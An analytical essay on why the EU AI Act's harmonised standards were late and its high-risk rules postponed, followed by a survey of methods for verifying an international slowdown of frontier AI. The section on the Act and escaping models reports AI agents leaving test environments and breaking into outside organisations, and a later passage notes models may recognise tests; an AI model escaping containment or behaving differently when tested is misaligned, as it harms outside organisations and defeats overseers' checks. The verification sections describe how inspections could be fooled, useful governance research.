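Auditors need criteria to judge a company against, and the EU's AI Act leaves most of its criteria to technical standards. This makes the Act the closest thing to a test of the view that governance lacks tools. Legislators had already decided which uses of AI to regulate most strictly and what the companies behind them must do. But the standards explaining how to comply came late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules.

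The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules require providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. A robust system keeps working when its input contains errors or changes unexpectedly.

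### How a harmonised standard works

The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards and also adopts suitable international ones.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legislation. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat the company as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

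Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a standard, it has to choose its own accuracy tests and persuade a regulator that they are good enough. A cited standard prescribes the tests for the company to run, and a regulator who thinks they are inadequate has to explain why.

Companies may also show compliance in other ways, so they could still obey the law, but the missing standards made this more expensive and less certain, especially for small companies. The decision to wait was a judgement about cost as well as about what was technically possible.

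### Two missed deadlines and a new law

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives most of these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline to August |
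| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt faster procedures and aim to finish by the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
| July 2026 | The postponement becomes law |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard in the Official Journal |

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the committee began writing them while the law was still changing. After publication, the committee had nine months until the first deadline. The standards were still drafts a month before that deadline, when *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reported on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI.

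The Commission first proposed a flexible delay. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards, or substitutes such as its own guidelines, were available, with two final dates as a limit. The adopted law keeps only the final dates. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Fixed dates are easier to plan for. The flexible version would also have given companies with experts on the committee an incentive to draft slowly, because doing so could have postponed their own obligations.

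The National Law Review reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in preparing standards and to EU countries being late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Qualified assessors may be hard to find, but a government can decide which agency will enforce a law without new science. The EU's explanation therefore supports both the view that tools are missing and the view that institutions are the limit.

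In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo rejects both explanations, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. If that is right, finished standards will make the law easier to follow but won't fix its excessive demands.

### The standards that exist

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for the Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard that covers how a provider controls and documents its work throughout a system's life. It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It does not specify how accurate a provider's hiring software, for example, has to be.

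The other standards were still under development. They include CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on keeping logs, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, both drafts in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its citation to 14 October, three months later. If CEN and CENELEC published the rest at the end of 2026 and citation again took three months, providers of stand-alone systems would have about eight months to adapt before the rules applied to them.

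### Why the standards were late

One explanation is that nobody has agreed how to measure what the Act requires. While a standard for lifts can state the load a cable must bear, a standard for robustness has to specify which of the countless possible changes to an AI system's input a tester should try, and how many failures are acceptable.

Effects on fundamental rights are even harder to write standards for. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud when no standard defines an acceptable rate of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged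 claims are honest.

With good records, testers could measure all of these numbers. But measurement cannot settle how many innocent people an agency may accuse. That is a political choice, and a committee of engineers is poorly placed to make it. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. According to Just Security, there was no published standard that could have forced an earlier correction. The Act's requirements can also conflict, for example if the most accurate system is one that people cannot effectively oversee. Better science would show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a system that people can oversee, but someone would still have to decide whether the loss was worth it.

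The first finished standard fits this explanation, because a committee can describe good management without agreeing on how to measure robustness. The draft standard on logging fits less well, because recording what a system does raises fewer scientific difficulties, yet that standard was also more than a year late. Something else must have slowed the work.

The standards bodies' procedures are a likely cause of the delay. These bodies work by consensus, which takes time when companies, consumer groups and experts from many countries disagree. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CMS reports that the measures also reduced the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned they could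 damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 eight months later. It may have been almost ready anyway, but CEN and CENELEC evidently believe their procedures slow the work, since they chose to shorten them.

There may also have been too few suitable experts. Just Security argues that standards bodies often lack the money for this work, and that few people understand both the engineering questions of how systems fail and how to test them and the legal questions of responsibility and rights. This is plausible, but Just Security doesn't count the experts available or needed. The emergency measures count slightly against the argument. CEN and CENELEC handed the late drafts to fewer people, all of whom were already active in the work, which suggests that reaching agreement was a bigger problem than finding enough people. However, this evidence is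 weak because new recruits would have needed time to learn the job.

The last explanation is industry pressure. Just Security notes that companies that help draft the standards have a reason to keep the requirements loose. *European standardization in flux*, an article on control over these standards, cites a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The report's title accuses large technology companies of setting their own AI standards. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, concerned the range of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

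This is evidence of concern about companies' influence, but not evidence that companies caused the delay. A company that wants legal certainty would prefer a loose standard early, while a company that wants to avoid the rules benefits from delay. Companies also did not write the first standard alone. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed from the start. Outsiders could judge companies' influence better if they could see who proposed and blocked each change.

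Slow procedure is the explanation for the delay with the best direct evidence. Neither it nor industry pressure is a lack of knowledge, and more research on AI's risks would do little to fix a shortage of experts. Only the difficulty of measurement involves missing knowledge, and only in part, because many of the open questions are about what society should accept.

### A code of practice in place of standards

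The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, and the postponement didn't change that. They applied even though the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026.

A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts including Yoshua Bengio, served as a stopgap. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western developers signed it, with the notable exception of Meta. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only harmonised standards provide a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's briefing.

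The code is evidence against a simple version of the view that tools are missing, since these rules took effect without any harmonised standards. But shared standards matter most when a rule covers many companies with little money. If working out how to comply costs each company €200,000, the total for 15 frontier developers is €3 million, which they can easily afford. For 5,000 makers of high-risk systems, the total is €1 billion, and many small firms might leave the market.

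The code also left some details to be specified later. One of its commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, addresses how developers should interpret that commitment and offers them a detailed checklist. By then, developers had been subject to the underlying duties for more than a year.

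### The Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3% of yearly sales. According to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, it can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

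These powers could change what regulators see. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, after months of requests. The Commission now has a legal basis for such requests. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that 60 independent experts support the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

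The office could still run short of staff or political support. The July law requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. Enforcement against American companies may also provoke the US government. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

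### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The first serious use of these powers concerns the AI agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026 and broke into outside organisations. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

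The Commission could open formal investigations in December or wait until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any, and a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act does not specify whether a test becomes a real-world test when an agent breaks out of a simulation that its developers thought was sealed.

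The Commission told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the exemption cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

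The Commission's reading may succeed, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" far. If that phrase covers using a model inside the company that built it, a court could reasonably ask what remains of the exemption. The exemption would be harder to claim for tests of a model already on sale. It may also protect academics less than large companies. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face may lose the exemption. A researcher who shares an experimental program could then have more duties than a company whose unreleased model attacks someone else's servers.

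Standards would not have prevented this problem. The exemption makes sense if an unreleased model can do no harm outside the laboratory, and in 2024 legislators had little evidence that one could. Lagodinsky now says that the risk arises when a technology becomes available to its developer, before public release. The gap in the law therefore comes partly from a lack of knowledge about the risk, as does the reporting threshold that excluded the first escapes from California's law.

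Lawyers also dispute what the Commission could do if it found a violation. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and government adviser in Ireland, told MLex that the Commission's strongest power is to impose fines and that it cannot keep a model off the European market, but The Next Web reports that the Commission can restrict market access. Scannell's claim is stronger as a practical point than as a legal one, because a restriction may achieve little if people can still reach the model over the internet.

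### Who writes the measures

While standards are missing, providers decide for themselves what the law requires. Just Security objects that providers therefore write the measures that regulators and courts later use to judge them. If a company certifies its software as "sufficiently accurate" and nobody has defined the phrase, its internal documents may become the definition. Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. The code of practice passes this test only in part, because developers write their own safety frameworks and set their own thresholds.

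Public bodies have written usable measures before. American law forbids hiring practices that cause unjustified racial disparities, but it included no method for measuring them until federal agencies issued guidelines in 1978. The guidelines specified how to compare groups and what kind of study shows that a test predicts performance at work. Auditors in New York still use the 0.8 ratio from them. But the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper tests and have not produced an equivalent for machine learning, so employers and software companies work out the rest themselves.

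Missing details can also stop a law from passing. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left its main terms for a government department to define later. Companies, unions, academics and civil society groups complained that they could not evaluate rules that didn't exist yet, and the bill died in 2025.

Defenders of company involvement reply that developers know their systems best, and that a standard written without their help may be impossible to apply. At the G7 summit of June 2026, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society also take part and the results are enforceable. Just Security concedes that a provider that writes its own measure also risks having a court reject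 it later.

The reply is convincing where a public body examines the companies' work and can refuse it, as the Commission can when it decides whether to cite a harmonised standard. That safeguard requires officials who can recognise a loose standard. Just Security proposes that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together from the start, and that research funders pay for concepts both can use, but it doesn't expect either change to be enough to close the gap. Until the gap is closed, a person whom an AI system wrongly flags for fraud may have no way of knowing that the company behind the system also decided how many such mistakes were acceptable.

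## Tools for checking a slowdown in AI development

Standards mostly help companies that intend to obey a rule. An agreement to slow down frontier AI would also need ways to detect cheating, because a company or country that kept going while its rivals slowed would gain a lead. The claim that tools are missing is therefore strongest for a slowdown, the policy the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories had in mind. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an ambitious version, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Within the United States, the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

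A government can order chipmakers and cloud providers to help it check its own companies, but countries checking each other have no such power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) prepares for the possibility that a government will get its chip designers, manufacturers, data centres and AI developers to deceive inspectors together.

### What inspectors would have to establish

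Baker and colleagues would base the checks on computing power, because frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Other inputs are harder to track, since electricity has many other uses and an algorithm takes up almost no space. Companies and countries would declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

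- Did the chips do the work their owner declared?
- Does that work comply with the agreement?
- Did the declared data centres also do work that nobody declared?
- Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful cheat would build the data centre, and the whole system would have only about a 30% chance of catching it.

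| Method | What it would show | What it could miss | State of development, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where large numbers of chips are and who owns them | Chips sold before tracking began | Technically simpler than the other hardware methods |
| Classifying work by power use and similar signals | Whether chips are training a model or running one | What kind of model it is | Unclear whether it would work between rival countries |
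| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether a training run went as declared | Undeclared runs, and fakes designed to pass | Pilot system under construction |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Encrypted traffic | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data each chip used | Work on chips whose security someone has broken | Basic versions are common but probably breakable |
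| Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Violations by small, loyal groups | Usable with little preparation |

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computing done in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their estimate rested on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. The tools were still unfinished in November 2026, when Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements would require further research and testing.

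### Counting and locating chips

To track chips, a manufacturer would give each one an identity that is hard to fake, and owners would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask to see them. Random checks work well because a violation would have to involve many chips to be useful to the violator. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that was missing.

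That calculation covers only registered chips. Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024, and inspectors would have to trace such chips after they had shipped. To find secret data centres, inspectors could use satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, and records from companies that supply other equipment. To avoid detection, an owner might build underground or under water, or spread the work over many small sites. But few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and their employees might reveal the project.

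Inspectors could also borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the design of nuclear facilities during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. The agency also increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this surveillance as a precedent for continuous checks on chips.

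### Working out what the chips are doing

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose checking a slowdown among companies with a system similar to financial accounting. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the user, the time and the code or model involved. It would then sort the jobs into categories such as research that makes AI more capable, other research and serving customers. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of their examples, a slowdown reduces capabilities research from 66% to 20% of the company's computing power.

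Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a slowdown would create. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than its limit. Under a tighter limit, the same error would exceed the limit by a larger proportion. For a company with a million chips, the difference is 60,000 chips, enough for a large secret project.

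Rival countries would not let each other read these logs, so they need methods that reveal less. Training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns, and a program can learn to tell them apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving inspectors temporary access to code, so that they can record the signals while knowing for certain what the chips are doing. They could train the program on these recordings and then use it at other times and places. This may not work between countries, according to the paper. Even if it did, the program could not distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

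Inspectors can check a declared training run in more detail by re-running part of it. The developer saves copies of its model during training, along with the code and data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick a stretch at random, repeat it on chips they trust and see whether they get approximately the same result. Since researchers have already forged an earlier kind of training proof, inspectors would need further tests for fakes. They would also need power meters, because an accurate record of one training run does not rule out a second run on the same chips. If the data centre used much more power than the declared work required, the declaration is incomplete.

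Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that the hardware engineering firm is building a pilot of this method with one rack of Nvidia chips and devices that record the traffic between them. A country-wide system might need one such device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

Chips could also keep their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate for each job the chip runs. In principle, no other tool gives inspectors a clearer view, but the security has to withstand attacks by a government. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

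Relying on people to report violations may be easier than using any of these devices. Not counting outside collaborators, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential whistleblowers. Outside evaluators with permanent access to a company could help in the same way. However, companies need fewer people as they automate AI research, and the signatories wanted the option of a slowdown because that automation may be close. Human reporting is the method closest to ready, but it could therefore be least effective when governments most need to check a slowdown.

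### Progress that needs few chips

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware, and inspectors cannot count algorithmic improvements. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if an agreement only delays large training runs, software improvements will accumulate in the meantime. AI could then advance suddenly once someone approves the next run, or a rival could steal the improvements first.

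Lifland would limit the computing power that companies use for research, since new algorithms usually have to be tested in experiments. This requires distinguishing research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard. They count work that does both as capabilities research, so a strict limit would also hold back some safety research.

Limits on chips also become less effective as algorithms improve. If a dangerous capability requires 10,000 chips for three months, and better algorithms cut that requirement to a third each year, about 370 chips would be enough after three years, too few for methods designed to find thousands. Baker and colleagues accept that violations will become easier and that no agreement of this kind can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give people time to prepare defences.

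### Whether the tools have to come first

According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The history of limits on nuclear tests is less clear-cut. Amodo cites two episodes from it, the American research programme Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment, as models for AI.

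Project Vela began in 1959 to find ways of detecting nuclear explosions from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections. The first Vela satellites went into orbit a week after the treaty took effect.

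In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. Both said they would respect the limit in the meantime, but American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations based on disputed seismic evidence. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

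Governments can therefore reach an agreement before the tools are ready, but the available tools affect what it covers and how much each side trusts it. The experiment also required political will, since each government had to admit the other's scientists to a nuclear test site. Negotiators working on AI start from a worse position in one respect, because seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from another continent, but nobody outside a data centre can reliably tell what its chips are computing.

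A country that wanted an agreement today could still have a crude one. The draft treaty requires owners to switch off any AI chips that inspectors cannot check well enough, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that better tools "are what would let data centers turn back on". With them, customers could keep using existing models while research slowed. Without them, a slowdown would be much more expensive and so less likely, but still possible.

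*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* argues for far more work on verification. It also concedes that countries currently favour faster AI development, and that being able to check an agreement is unlikely to change this by itself.

### What would start, set and end a slowdown

Even with a perfect verification system, someone would have to decide what to enforce. Lifland distinguishes unconditional slowdowns, such as permanently limiting AI research to 10% of computing power, from conditional ones triggered by a risk assessment or a capability threshold. A conditional slowdown interferes less with development while the risk is low, but it depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

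Experts agree on what should trigger a pause mainly in general terms. In a survey cited by *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for pauses based on dangerous-capability tests, 93% of 51 experts thought that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This result doesn't establish which capabilities are dangerous enough, so two governments could accept the principle but never agree that it was time to pause.

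Supporters of a slowdown openly disagree about how large it should be. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a pace that is still much faster than today's. The plan reported by Axios would stretch development over many years. Choosing between them requires judging how dangerous fast progress is and how much a delay would reduce the danger. It also requires knowing how a limit on computing power affects progress, since halving the computing power used for research would not necessarily halve the speed of discovery.

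The hardest decision may be when to end a slowdown. If its purpose is to prevent cyberattacks, governments could end it once the owners of important software had found and fixed most of its flaws. Ending a slowdown meant to prevent loss of control would require developers to show that their models can be trusted, which they cannot do reliably with current tests. The tools for enforcing such an agreement might stop working before developers could provide that proof, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

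### Building the tools before deciding

The best reason to start before these questions are settled is that the work will take years. If Harack and colleagues are right that it needs five, a serious effort that began in 2027 would finish around 2032, and one that began in the middle of a crisis would probably finish too late. Research has been cheap so far. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, about the price of 140 of the chips the devices would monitor. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to speed up this work.

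Danny Sawyer of Google signed "Pacing the Frontier" even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Tool builders cannot completely ignore the unsettled questions. Some tools can check only one kind of claim, so Amodo wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

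Opponents have good reason to worry about surveillance and control. If chips need a licence to work, whoever issues the licences can decide who uses AI, and a hostile government might find a way to switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action and exempt small users. That exemption would be harder to keep as algorithms improved, because inspectors would have to monitor smaller groups of chips to catch the same violation.

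Verification could also expose the secrets that give a company or country its lead. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some agreements, especially those that cover military uses. One remedy is a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies the chips and makes sure they run the tests properly, while the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. Inspectors receive little more than a yes or no about the code and models tested there. This protects secrets well, but it gives inspectors little information for resolving an ambiguous result.

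The greatest danger may be false confidence in these methods, since few have been tested against an opponent with a government's resources. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes the failures. Baker and colleagues would go further and have intelligence agencies try to break the methods before anyone relies on them. A country that trusted an untested system might hold back its own developers for years while a rival kept developing AI in secret. It would be safer with a cruder agreement that inspectors could check by confirming that the machines were off.
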